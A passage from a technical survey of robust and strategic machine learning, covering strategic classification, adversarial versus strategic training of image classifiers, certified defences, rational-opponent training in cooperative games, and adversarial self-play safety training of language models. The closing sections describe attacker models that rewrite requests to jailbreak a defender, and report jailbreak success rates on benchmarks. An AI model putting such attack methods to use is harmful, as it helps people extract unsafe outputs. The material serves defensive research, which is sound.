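
$$\max\big\{0,\;1-y\,(\text{score}+u_*\|\beta\|_*)\big\}.$$

The loss is never below the 0-1 loss. A larger dual norm raises it on unqualified people and lowers it on qualified people, which matches the two opposing effects in the school example.

This loss is not convex in the weights, so training might get stuck at a poor solution. The usual remedy is to add a penalty on large weights, but a Euclidean penalty would have to be very large if any feature were easy to change. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that a penalty proportional to the dual norm is enough if its coefficient is at least the share of qualified people. The same coefficient works for every cost function in the set.

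The first algorithm finds the worst cost for the current classifier, adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that cost, and repeats. The cost affects the loss only through a single number, the dual norm, and the average loss is piecewise linear in that number. The algorithm therefore sorts the training examples and checks every point where the slope changes.

A shorter search would be enough. Each person's loss is a convex function of the dual norm, so the average loss is convex too, and a convex function on an interval is highest at one of the ends. The worst case is therefore either the lowest cost the set allows for every feature or the highest. Either can be worse, so the learner needs to prepare for both, but only for these two. This shortcut depends on the surrogate loss, because the 0-1 error can be highest at a cost in between.

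After $T$ steps, the algorithm's worst-case loss exceeds the lowest achievable value by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the gap takes four times as many steps. A second algorithm uses a small random sample of the data at each step and converges at the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. To find the worst cost without using all the data, it keeps a list of candidate costs and gives more weight to those that currently lead to a higher loss.

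These guarantees concern the surrogate loss, so they only put an upper limit on the worst-case error rate, and only if the true cost lies in the set. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture that the limit would weaken gradually for costs just outside the set, but they do not prove this. Their work is entirely theoretical, so it does not show how much accuracy the method would gain or lose on real applicants.

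### When this year's classifier changes next year's costs

All the uncertainty sets so far were fixed before the learner chose a classifier. In university admissions, however, the choice of classifier may change what applicants pay later. When many American colleges stopped requiring standardised tests during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

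Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, posted in June, model this with two years of applicants. In year one, the university knows the cost matrix $\Sigma_0$ and announces a classifier $\beta$. That choice determines the set $\Omega(\beta)$ of conditions that could arise in year two. The university then observes the actual condition $\omega$, and with it the new cost matrix $\Sigma(\omega)$, before it picks a second classifier $\beta'$ for the new applicants. In year one it therefore solves

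$$\min_{\beta}\Big[R_{\Sigma_0}(\beta)+\max_{\omega\in\Omega(\beta)}\;\min_{\beta'}R_{\Sigma(\omega)}(\beta')\Big],$$

where $R_\Sigma$ is the average of Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's loss under the cost matrix $\Sigma$. Since $\beta$ appears inside $\Omega$, the university can choose a classifier partly to rule out the costs it fears.

The exact problem took almost five hours to solve by brute force. Alhanouti and colleagues replaced the dual norm with a simpler upper bound and made the problem linear, which cut the time to about 12 seconds. On average, the resulting solutions had a total loss 24.5% above the optimum.

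For their main experiment, they generated 10,000 applicants from published statistics on SAT scores and extracurricular activities. A weighted sum of the two features, with 85% of the weight on the SAT, determined who was qualified, apart from some random mislabelling. They compared their method with a baseline that ignores the effect of this year's classifier on next year's costs. The figures are averages per 100 applicants:

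| | Year one, their method | Year one, baseline | Year two, their method | Year two, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 26.80 | 25.92 | 7.43 | 23.74 |
| Qualified applicants who manipulate | 23.52 | 9.12 | 0.18 | 1.84 |
| Unqualified applicants who manipulate | 13.44 | 24.64 | 2.30 | 16.46 |

Their method makes about one more error in year one and 16 fewer in year two. Total errors over both years fall from 49.66 to 34.23. Its first classifier leads to a smaller set of possible costs for year two, and manipulation is more expensive throughout that set.

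The improvement is surprisingly large, because the actual cost is known by the time either method chooses its second classifier. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's result on known costs implies that either method could have cancelled the effect of manipulation by raising its threshold. The baseline's extra errors in year two must therefore come from limits on the classifiers it could choose or from training on a surrogate loss. A better training method for known costs might remove much of the improvement.

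The result also depends on how Alhanouti and colleagues chose to make the classifier affect costs. In their experiment, putting more weight on a feature can make it cheaper to change the following year. Their account of test-optional admissions suggests the opposite, since colleges that gave tests less weight made preparing for them cheaper. If costs moved that way, the university might do better to put more weight on a feature to make it expensive to manipulate.

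The benefits and burdens also fall on different people. Over the two years, the number of unqualified applicants who manipulate their inputs drops from 41.10 to 15.74, but the number of qualified applicants who do so rises from 10.96 to 23.70. That increase comes entirely from year one, when qualified applicants have to make changes that the baseline would not have required.

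## What image-classification experiments show

Whether a learner should act on a belief about its opponent depends on how much accuracy it loses by preparing for the worst case and how much it loses if the belief is wrong. Ehrenberg and colleagues measured both losses by training image classifiers against some opponents and testing them against others. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs, with three types of network: VGG, ResNet18 and a vision transformer, which divides an image into small squares and learns how they relate to each other. Every opponent could change each colour value by at most 8/255, so the opponents differed only in their goals.

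The experiments compared ordinary, adversarial and strategic training for each type of network. The figures below are for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 unless otherwise stated.

### The price of preparing for every error

The network labelled 93.1% of unaltered photographs correctly after ordinary training and 79.8% after adversarial training, so it made almost three times as many mistakes on them. In return, the adversarially trained network's accuracy against the opponent was 45.5%.

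Whether that is a good exchange depends on what share of photographs an opponent alters. Ordinary networks misclassify nearly all altered photographs. On CIFAR-10, for example, the ordinary VGG network classified less than 1% of them correctly. If the ordinary ResNet18 gets every altered photograph wrong, the adversarially trained one makes fewer mistakes overall only when the opponent alters more than 23% of all photographs. In Goodfellow's comparison, which used different models, the break-even point was 7.1%.

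Few systems face that much tampering, but the calculation assumes that every mistake does equal harm. If an opponent alters one photograph in a hundred, adversarial training still reduces total harm when a mistake on an altered photograph does at least 29 times as much harm as a mistake on an unaltered one. That might be true of a face recognition system that guards a building. It seems less likely for a car, where misreading a stop sign is dangerous whether or not someone put stickers on it.

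### How much harm each opponent does

Most opponents lower the adversarially trained network's accuracy less than its score of 45.5% suggests. The table shows its accuracy against opponents with different targets. The last column gives the drop from its accuracy on unaltered photographs, in percentage points.

| Opponent | Targets per true label | Accuracy | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.8% | – |
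| Single-target, average | 1 | 69.9% | 9.9 |
| Anti-semantic | 4 or 6 | 67.4% | 12.4 |
| Three-target, average | 3 | 58.5% | 21.3 |
| Semantic | 3 or 5 | 49.6% | 30.2 |
| Adversarial | 9 | 45.5% | 34.3 |

The similarity of the targets to the true label matters more than their number. The anti-semantic opponent, who wants animals mistaken for vehicles and vice versa, has more targets than the average three-target opponent but does little more than half as much harm. The semantic opponent, who wants errors within either group, does 88% as much harm as the adversarial opponent.

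The figures also give a rough estimate of how many wrong labels an opponent can cause for each vulnerable photograph. If the single-target average represents all nine wrong labels equally, the losses from nine opponents, each seeking a different label, would add up to 89.1 points. Only 34.3 points' worth of photographs are vulnerable, so an opponent can make the classifier give a typical vulnerable photograph two or three of the nine wrong labels. This leaves room for a learner to benefit from knowing which labels the opponent wants. The estimate assumes that the simulated attacks find every error an opponent could cause, which they sometimes fail to do.

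### Training against the right opponent

Ehrenberg and colleagues found that training a network against the opponent's actual utility made it about 6 to 10 points more accurate against that opponent than adversarial training did. The gain was larger when the opponent's targets were semantically distant from the true labels.

One explanation is that much of adversarial training goes toward the hardest distinctions. To stop an opponent from turning a cat into a dog, a network has to ignore many of the fine details that distinguish cats from dogs. If the opponent only wants cats to be classified as trucks, the network can keep using those details. Zhang and Evans saw a similar pattern in handwritten digits. After training against all errors, their network could not rule out a change from 9 to 4 for 10% of the nines, compared with 0.26% of the ones for a change from 1 to 9.

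Knowing only a set that contains the opponent's utility helped the learner less. Semantic training raised accuracy against semantic opponents from 49.6% to 52.5%, and anti-semantic training raised accuracy against anti-semantic opponents from 67.4% to 73.4%. The difference between these gains fits the table above, since ruling out errors within groups eliminates most of the possible harm, but ruling out errors across groups eliminates little.

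The semantic gain of 2.9 points needs some caution because differences in how a program approximates the opponent can have a larger effect. Adversarial training and training against an opponent with an adversarial fallback have the same objective, yet the resulting networks differed by 4.7 points in adversarial accuracy. The anti-semantic gain and the gains from a single known utility are larger, although the same difference in simulated attacks may account for part of them.

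Some comparisons showed no gain. ResNet18 was no more accurate on unaltered photographs with semantic training than with adversarial training, so a learner who switches still takes the full loss of accuracy on those photographs. If semantic opponents alter one photograph in ten, switching raises overall accuracy by about 0.3 points.

On CIFAR-100, anti-semantic training gave the VGG network no advantage either. A large number of labels can make an anti-semantic set almost universal. For example, if 100 labels form 20 groups of five, 9,500 of the 9,900 possible label changes are between groups. The 400 changes within groups, which the learner excludes, are only 4% of the total, though they may be the easiest to cause.

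### When the belief is wrong

Strategic training leaves the learner unprotected against some errors, so its accuracy falls if the opponent turns out to want those errors. Semantic training reduced accuracy against the adversarial opponent from 45.5% to 40.7%, and anti-semantic training reduced it to 33.4%.

| Training | Gain if the belief is right | Loss if the opponent wants any error |
|---|---|---|
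| Semantic | 2.9 points | 4.8 points |
| Anti-semantic | 6.0 points | 12.1 points |

Suppose a learner considers only these two possibilities and cares only about altered photographs. Semantic training is the better choice if the learner is at least 62% sure of its belief, and anti-semantic training if it is at least 67% sure. The "mild knowledge" of the opponent's incentives that Ehrenberg and colleagues say can be useful therefore has to exclude little and be fairly certain to be true. Any improvement in clean accuracy would lower these thresholds.

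If these are the only two networks and the only two possibilities, minimising the worst regret favours adversarial training over strategic training, even though regret seemed to be the natural standard for the complaint that adversarial training is too conservative. A learner who keeps adversarial training loses at most 2.9 or 6.0 points, depending on which set it could have used, while one who switches to strategic training risks losing 4.8 or 12.1.

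An opponent who knows which errors the learner has left undefended is more dangerous still. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested VGG networks on CIFAR-10 against such opponents:

| Training | Opponent's targets | Accuracy after strategic training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Across groups | 48.5% | 56.8% |
| Anti-semantic | Within a group | 23.8% | 46.4% |

Anti-semantic training halved the network's accuracy against the errors that the training ignored. Those errors were also easier to cause, so the training choice that offers the largest gain also leaves the network most vulnerable to the errors it ignores.

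The likelihood of such an opponent depends on why people attack the system. Someone who wants cars to speed past a junction gains nothing from other mistakes, however poorly the car maker has defended against them. But many people can examine a classifier once it is on the road. If they find that it easily mistakes yield signs for stop signs, that weakness may attract someone who wants traffic to stop and who would have left a better-defended car alone. The learner's choice of defence can therefore change which opponents it meets, and a fixed uncertainty set does not account for this.

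### Hedging

A learner can act on its belief without relying on it completely. In hedged training, most of the simulated attacks come from the expected opponent and the rest from others. If $u$ is the expected utility, $v_1,\ldots,v_n$ are the others and $\epsilon$ is the share of training devoted to them, the learner solves

$$\min_f\;\Big[(1-\epsilon)\,L_u(f)+\frac{\epsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_{v_i}(f)\Big].$$

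With $\epsilon=0$, this is training against one known utility. Ehrenberg and colleagues used hedging to recover some of the protection that such training loses when the opponent has a different utility. In theory, hedging cannot improve the learner's performance against the expected opponent, because the learner then minimises a different average.

Hedging works better against some surprises than others. Take photographs of cats, and suppose the learner expects an opponent who wants the label "truck". It sets $\epsilon=0.2$ and divides this weight equally among eight opponents, one for each of the other wrong labels. The objective then treats vulnerable photographs very differently:

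| What an allowed change can turn the cat into | Contribution to the hedged objective |
|---|---|
| "Truck" only | 0.8 |
| One other label only | 0.025 |
| All eight other labels, but not "truck" | 0.2 |
| Any wrong label | 1 |

Adversarial training would give all four photographs a weight of 1. The hedged learner gains little from protecting a photograph of a cat that can be misclassified only as a dog, even though an opponent who wants images classified as dogs would cause that error every time. Hedging therefore suits a learner whose belief may be wrong in no particular direction, but it offers less protection against an opponent who looks for the weakest point.

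To prepare for the latter, the learner could put the remaining weight on the adversarial utility. Each photograph that can be misclassified as something other than "truck" would contribute 0.2, whether one such wrong label or eight were within reach. This would spread the weight over vulnerable photographs instead of over labels. It would also make the network more like an adversarially trained one, with lower clean accuracy.

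### Learning the utility from attacks

Strategic training is useful only if the defender has a belief about the opponent that is worth acting on. The defender can form one from past attacks, which leave two kinds of evidence: the labels that the classifier output for the altered photographs, and the changes made to those photographs, called attack vectors. Ehrenberg and colleagues considered inference from both.

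When attacks succeed, the learner can easily infer the opponent's targets from the classifier's labels. If an opponent has one target for each true label and keeps getting cats labelled as trucks, its target for cats is "truck". Almost every attack on a classifier without defences works, so the learner can find the targets quickly. Successful attacks are much rarer on the adversarially trained ResNet18, where the average single-target opponent succeeds with only about one in eight of the photographs that the network would otherwise label correctly. The network also mislabels a fifth of unaltered photographs, so the learner has to distinguish the opponent's successes from ordinary mistakes. A good defence therefore leaves the learner with less evidence to justify switching to a more specialised one.

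The evidence needed also grows with the number of labels. A car maker with 43 kinds of road sign has 43 rows of the utility table to fill in, and attacks on stop signs are not direct evidence of what the opponent wants for speed limit signs.

The changes an opponent makes to an image can reveal the intended label even when the attack fails. An opponent who wants a cat classified as a truck changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the score for "truck". The learner can simulate an attack for each possible target and see which simulated change most resembles the real one.

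This comparison requires the original photograph, the classifier that the opponent used to design the attack, and a good guess at the attack algorithm. A researcher who simulates the attacks has all three, but a car's camera on the road records a sign with stickers on it and has no matching image without them. The opponent may also have used another algorithm or designed the stickers on a different network, and the changes would then follow different directions even if the aim were the same. Success on simulated attacks would show that the changes contain information about the opponent's aim, but not that a learner could extract it from the attacks of an unfamiliar opponent or one who deliberately includes misleading changes.

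### Guarantees against chosen errors

The accuracies reported so far are only as reliable as the attacks used to measure them. A certified defence avoids this problem by proving, for a particular photograph, that no allowed change can produce an unwanted label. If the method finds no proof, it counts the photograph as an error, so the certified error is an upper limit on the harm. Two groups have used such proofs to study defences against chosen errors.

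Zhang and Evans trained a small network on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 2/255. They measured certified error, the share of images for which a given misclassification could not be ruled out by proof. For animals misclassified as vehicles, it was 16.67% after training against all errors and 7.42% after training against only that kind. For vehicles misclassified as animals, it fell from 12.07% to 8.00%. Results on handwritten digits suggest that gains are larger when the opponent's aim is narrower. When the opponent wanted only to turn fours into nines, certified error fell from 10.08% to 1.02%. When the opponent wanted digits misread as any odd digit, which covers half of all label changes, it fell from 14.45% to 9.97%.

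Their networks also made fewer mistakes on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. The error fell from 31.80% to 26.65% with the animal defence and to 27.60% with the vehicle defence. Part of that improvement may come from their objective's separate term for unaltered photographs, which the baseline lacked. A fairer test would have given the baseline the same term and tuning.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to larger networks. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a photograph, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that label, $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. If the most common label is correct, no change with a Euclidean length below

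$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big]$$

can make the output wrong, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the function $\Phi$ for the standard bell curve. In practice, the program estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

A learner who needs to guard against only some wrong labels can set $p_B$ to the probability of the most likely of those. Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the classifier labels noisy copies of a cat photograph "cat" 60% of the time, "dog" 30% and "truck" 2%. The standard formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the radius for "truck" alone is 0.58. An opponent who can make changes of length 0.5 might therefore change the label to "dog" but cannot change it to "truck". Knowing which label the opponent wants gives a stronger guarantee even before any retraining.

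Xin and colleagues then trained networks to enlarge the radius for chosen errors. The table gives the share of relevant CIFAR-10 photographs with a guarantee against changes of length 0.5:

| Errors that matter | Best standard method | Standard method with extra weight on the relevant photographs | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true label to one wrong label | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| One true label to several wrong labels | 45.2% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
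| One true label to any wrong label | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |

The new method classified 67.3% to 67.5% of unaltered photographs correctly, slightly more than the 65.4% to 66.9% for the standard methods. Most of the gain comes from giving some photographs more weight, and in the last row an existing method can do this almost as well. The learner also has a different kind of knowledge in that row, since it knows which photographs the opponent will attack but not which label the opponent wants.

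The method also helped with medical images. Xin and colleagues treated mistaking a malignant skin lesion for a benign one as ten times as costly as the reverse. The method certified 34.4% of the relevant images, compared with 21.1% for the best standard method, but still left about two thirds without a guarantee. Overall accuracy barely changed.

These results support the claim that a learner gains by concentrating on errors there is good reason to fear. They don't replicate strategic training, because the experiments use different defences and define the important errors by their harm to the user. The experiments also measure protection only against the chosen errors, so they don't show how much protection the networks lost against other errors. That loss matters if the learner might have chosen the wrong errors.

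### Using incentives or assuming the worst

Ehrenberg and colleagues present knowledge of incentives as an inductive bias, an assumption that helps a learner choose among models when the data alone can't determine which is best. Every useful inductive bias can be wrong, so the risk of being wrong about incentives is not by itself a reason to ignore what one knows about them. Their experiments give good support for strategic training when an opponent's aims are narrow, stable and far from the errors the network makes most easily. The support is weak for semantic opponents, who prefer those easy errors.

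Later papers have taken up the idea without repeating the experiments. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, from the same research group, studies what people facing a classifier know about it, and simulates their behaviour instead of attacks on images. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, support the worst-case approach. In their setting, a leader announces a prediction rule and a follower then changes some of the inputs. The leader knows which inputs the follower can change but may not know why the follower would change them. The leader's loss cannot exceed the worst loss over all the allowed changes, whatever the follower wants. This is the feasibility bound in a setting where changing the inputs can also change the outcome.

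Kühne and colleagues give the example of an insurer who predicts claims from a car's colour and its safety features. Drivers who want a lower premium might choose another colour, which doesn't make them safer, or add safety features, which does. The insurer can limit the resulting errors by using only inputs whose relationship to claims stays the same whatever drivers do. Kühne and colleagues give conditions under which the best predictor of this kind is also the best in the worst case. Under those conditions, the insurer doesn't need to model what drivers want. An image classifier can't rely on such inputs when the opponent can alter every pixel, so it has to give up some accuracy to gain protection.

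Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that many threats don't justify the drawbacks of a robust model, because an attack is unlikely or a safeguard outside the model works better. They also identify cases where robust models are necessary. Their argument applies to both kinds of robust training, since adversarial training lowered ResNet18's clean accuracy by 13.3 points and the semantic alternative recovered none of that loss. For example, a car maker that can check a camera's reading against a map of known stop signs may get more protection from the map than from either method, while keeping the ordinary network's accuracy of 93.1%.

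## Training agents and language models against an opponent

In reinforcement learning, both the learner and its opponent can be policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. Training adjusts a policy to earn more reward. A developer who wants a robust policy can train a second policy to defeat it, then train the first to withstand the second. This method has worked well in zero-sum games such as Go, but it can fail completely when the two sides are supposed to cooperate.

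### Partners who sabotage

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) explains the failure with a small matrix game. A kitchen example has the same structure. Two cooks share a narrow kitchen and a single reward. Each can walk clockwise or counterclockwise, and they get in each other's way unless they choose the same direction. The second cook can also block the plates, which ruins the meal whatever the first cook does.

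| First cook | Partner walks clockwise | Partner walks counterclockwise | Partner blocks the plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Counterclockwise | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose a developer wants the first cook to work well with unfamiliar partners, and trains a partner to minimize the first cook's reward. The partner blocks the plates, so every policy of the first cook earns −1. Since all policies do equally badly in this worst case, the first cook learns nothing. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, because the partner ruins its own reward too.

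Their remedy is rationality-preserving policy optimisation. The partner still tries to lower the first cook's reward, but its policy must be a best response to some policy that the first cook could have. If $\pi$ is the first cook's policy and $\rho$ the partner's, the partner solves

$$\min_{\rho}\;U(\pi,\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho\in\mathrm{BR}(\pi')\ \text{for some}\ \pi',$$

where $U$ is the first cook's reward and $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of the partner's best responses to $\pi'$. Walking counterclockwise meets the condition, because it is the best choice for anyone who expects the first cook to do the same. Blocking the plates does not, because walking earns more whatever the first cook does.

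The first cook can now learn to improve its worst-case reward. If it walks clockwise with probability $q$, the worst rational partner leaves it with an average reward of $\min(q,1-q)$. This is highest at $q=1/2$, so a first cook who picks a direction at random is guaranteed an average of 0.5 with any rational partner. Lauffer and colleagues derive the same guarantee in their game.

Both cooks in this game want a good meal, so the partner's reward is known, but the learner is unsure what the partner believes about the first cook. Ehrenberg and colleagues vary the opponent's utility and assume every opponent has seen the classifier. Lauffer and colleagues instead keep the utility fixed and vary the opponent's belief, which may be wrong.

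The condition rules out less than the word "rational" suggests, because the partner can hold any possible belief about what the first cook will do. Suppose the first cook could also start a fire, for a reward of −2 if the partner is walking and −1.5 if the partner is blocking the plates. Blocking is then the best response to a cook who starts fires, so it meets the condition, and the guarantee falls back to −1. A stricter rule could require the partner to expect sensible behaviour from the first cook.

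In a zero-sum game, the new method reduces to ordinary adversarial training. The proof takes two steps:

1. The opponent's reward is the negative of the victim's. A policy that minimises the victim's reward therefore maximises the opponent's own, which makes it a best response to the victim's actual policy.

2. The condition asks for a best response to some victim policy, and the actual one will do. The most harmful opponent therefore already meets the condition, and adding the condition changes nothing.

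### Training a rational opponent

A program cannot easily check whether a neural network is a best response to anything. Lauffer and colleagues enforce the condition indirectly by adding a third policy, the manipulator, which acts as the partner's practice teammate:

1. The partner practises with the manipulator for a few learning steps, each of which raises the reward they earn together.
2. The program pairs the updated partner with the victim and measures the victim's reward.
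3. It calculates how a change in the manipulator would have altered what the partner learned, and adjusts the manipulator so that the partner becomes worse for the victim.
4. The partner takes a real learning step with the adjusted manipulator, and the cycle repeats.

Training never rewards the partner for causing harm. The partner learns to cooperate with a teammate whose habits don't match the victim's. It also trains a little with the victim, since it might otherwise do badly merely because the victim's behaviour was unfamiliar. A trained network only approximates a best response, so the exact guarantee from the matrix game doesn't carry over.

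Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game for two. A policy trained with copies of itself scored 240 in a small kitchen, but only 4.6 with a partner that the new method found. The policy relied on the cooks passing each other clockwise, and the partner went counterclockwise.

They also re-examined two older methods that search for different styles of play by training agents to do well with their own partners and badly with others. In the same kitchen, agents from these methods earned 240 and 220 with their own partners but only 1.25 and 2 with others. The scores with others were low because the agents stood in front of the plate dispenser, not because their styles were incompatible. When they added the rationality condition to the first method, its agents earned 240 with both kinds of partner, so this kitchen apparently allows little variation in style.

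In another game, two agents earn a reward when they collect coins of the same colour, and neither can see where the other is. The table shows the average reward of four victims against three attacks. The regret attack searches for a partner with whom another agent does well but the victim does badly.

| How the victim trained | Unrestricted attack | Rational attack, lowest reward | Rational attack, highest regret |
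|---|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against an unrestricted opponent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a rational opponent | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational opponent, using regret | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted attack reduces every victim's reward to zero by collecting no coins, so good and bad policies score the same against it. Training against this attack produced a victim that got no reward with any player.

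The first row also shows a weakness in the rational attacks. The attack meant to minimize the victim's reward should do at least as much damage as any other rational partner, but it left the victim with 0.96, while the regret attack left it with 0.16. One of Ehrenberg and colleagues' road-sign networks showed the same anomaly. The lower figure in each row is therefore the better estimate, and even that may be too high.

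### Keeping several policies

A cook who picks a direction at random earns 0.5 on average, but could earn almost 1 by noticing which way the partner walks. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a defence that adapts in this way, in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*. Their attacker falsifies what an agent observes, within set limits. They wanted agents to withstand strong attacks without performing poorly when the attack is weak or absent.

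During training, the method collects undominated policies. A policy is dominated if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. Among the road-sign classifiers, a learner who faced only the yield-seeking and speed-seeking opponents would keep A, B and C and discard D. Once the agent is in use, the method draws one policy for each episode, giving more weight to policies that have earned more reward.

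With $K$ policies, $T$ episodes and $H$ steps per episode, the average regret is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{T}}+\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the most that the agent could lose because the collection lacks a better policy. Each step earns at most 1, so with five policies and 800 episodes the first term is about 20% of the highest possible reward. The collection may also need to be enormous. Liu and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which any collection of fewer than $2^H$ policies leaves $\delta$ at 1/4 or more.

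Small collections of policies worked well. On four simulated robots, each tested under five conditions from no attack to the strongest known attack, a collection of five policies earned the highest average reward in 19 of 20 comparisons. A walking robot earned a reward of 5,803 under the strongest attack, compared with 2,722 for the best single policy. But the method took up to 800 episodes to identify the best policy, and it must observe the reward after each one. It therefore suits a system with many encounters better than one that must succeed in its first encounter.

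### Two language models as opponents

A language model should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, including those that look suspicious. Developers can train it as a defender against an attacker, a language model that rewrites requests to provoke the wrong response. Three recent methods do this and differ in what they reward the attacker for.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrites a plain request, harmful or harmless, without changing the intent. As the defender, it responds to the rewritten request. A judge model then decides whether the response is harmful and whether it is a refusal.

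The defender earns rewards for giving a harmless response, refusing a harmful request and answering a harmless request. The attacker's main reward is the negative of the defender's, so the game is zero-sum apart from small extra rewards for following the required format and preserving the request's intent. Without harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

### What the equilibrium theorems guarantee

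Liu and colleagues prove a safety theorem for a simplified version of the game. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe response and at least 0 for a safe one, with 0 for a bare refusal. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible prompt is safe. They argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time, which would leave the defender with −1.
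2. The attacker cannot gain by changing its policy at equilibrium, so the defender's average reward must already be −1.
3. But the defender could refuse everything and earn at least 0. It would gain by changing its policy, so this was not an equilibrium.

The theorem covers every prompt, whatever a real attacker wants, but Wen, He and colleagues (2026) object in *MAGIC* that it guarantees safety only on average. A language model chooses its words partly at random and may respond to the same prompt in different ways, so the argument shows only that the average reward for each prompt is at least 0.

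Suppose the attacker at equilibrium sends only prompts for which refusal is the best response, so the defender's average score is 0. Suppose also that the defender answers some other prompt excellently 60% of the time, scoring 1, and unsafely 40% of the time, scoring −1. The defender averages 0.2 on that prompt, so a zero-sum attacker has no reason to send it. But a person who wants the unsafe answer and doesn't mind the excellent ones can repeat the prompt until they get it. The theorem's protection therefore depends on the attacker's aim.

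This gap exists only for prompts that the attacker never sends at equilibrium, because the defender must already respond optimally to the rest. Wen and colleagues close it by using a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender responds optimally to every prompt, even those never sent. Refusal earns at least 0, so the best response to any prompt does too. The defender gives only best responses, because sometimes giving a worse one would lower its average payoff. Every response it might give therefore earns at least 0.

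Their proof never uses the attacker's reward, so the result would be the same if the attacker were rewarded for gibberish, needless refusals or nothing at all. The proof is this general because it assumes that the defender is already optimal on prompts it may never have seen.

Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge this about theirs. Both also rely on a reward that correctly identifies unsafe responses. In practice, the attacker's reward determines which prompts the defender trains on.

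### An attacker that gains from gibberish

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy. Their method, AdvGame, trains the defender to answer harmless requests and to deflect harmful ones by steering the conversation towards safe information on a related subject. A zero-sum attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither answers nor deflects, and the defender would then get little practice at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

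AdvGame's attacker instead gains when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. In a simplified form, the two utility tables are:

| Attacker and request | Defender complies | Defender deflects | Defender produces gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, harmful request | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Zero-sum, harmless request | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AdvGame, harmful request | 1 | 0 | 0 |
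| AdvGame, harmless request | 0 | 1 | 0 |

AdvGame's attacker is a single-target opponent, rewarded for eliciting one particular wrong response to each kind of request. A defender that completely withstood the zero-sum attacker would withstand this one too, because the zero-sum attacker is rewarded for the same errors and others. The argument for the narrower reward is therefore that it makes training work better, which is also Robey and colleagues' argument for giving the two sides separate objectives. This argument is weaker than the one against sabotage in the kitchen, because a defender can learn to respond sensibly to prompts that once produced gibberish, while the first cook could do nothing about a partner who blocked the plates.

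The objection also applies less to Self-RedTeam than Paulus and colleagues suggest. Self-RedTeam's judge checks only for harm and refusal. Gibberish in response to a harmless request is normally neither harmful nor a refusal, so the defender would receive its full reward and the attacker would gain nothing. If the request is harmful, the defender loses its reward for refusing when it responds with gibberish, but it loses more when it gives a harmful answer, so the attacker still does better by provoking a harmful answer.

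### Benchmark results from three teams

All three teams tested their methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. The table shows the percentage of disguised harmful requests that succeeded on three benchmarks, and the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

| Tests by | Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
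| Self-RedTeam's team | Original | 27.8 | 86.4 | 39.0 | 99.2 |
| Self-RedTeam's team | Self-RedTeam | 16.1 | 48.9 | 22.2 | 97.9 |
| AdvGame's team | Original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 100.0 |
| AdvGame's team | Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 98.4 |
| AdvGame's team | AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 94.4 |
| MAGIC's team | Original | 36.3 | 70.1 | 32.7 | 99.2 |
| MAGIC's team | Self-RedTeam | 23.7 | 44.2 | 32.3 | 98.0 |
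| MAGIC's team | MAGIC | 5.5 | 19.8 | 4.3 | 96.8 |

All three teams agree that Self-RedTeam helps on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. On DAN, Liu and colleagues report a large improvement, but the other two teams tested the released model and found almost none. Both newer methods do much better than Self-RedTeam on all three benchmarks.

The same judge model rewarded MAGIC's defender in training and scored it afterwards, so MAGIC's figures need some caution. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, an automated attack that keeps revising its prompts succeeded 25.3% of the time against MAGIC and 31.9% against Self-RedTeam, a much smaller difference than in those figures.

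AdvGame's advantage is also limited to certain attacks. On Qwen, an attack that searches for strings of characters no person would write succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame to defend against attacks in readable language.

### Where the improvement comes from

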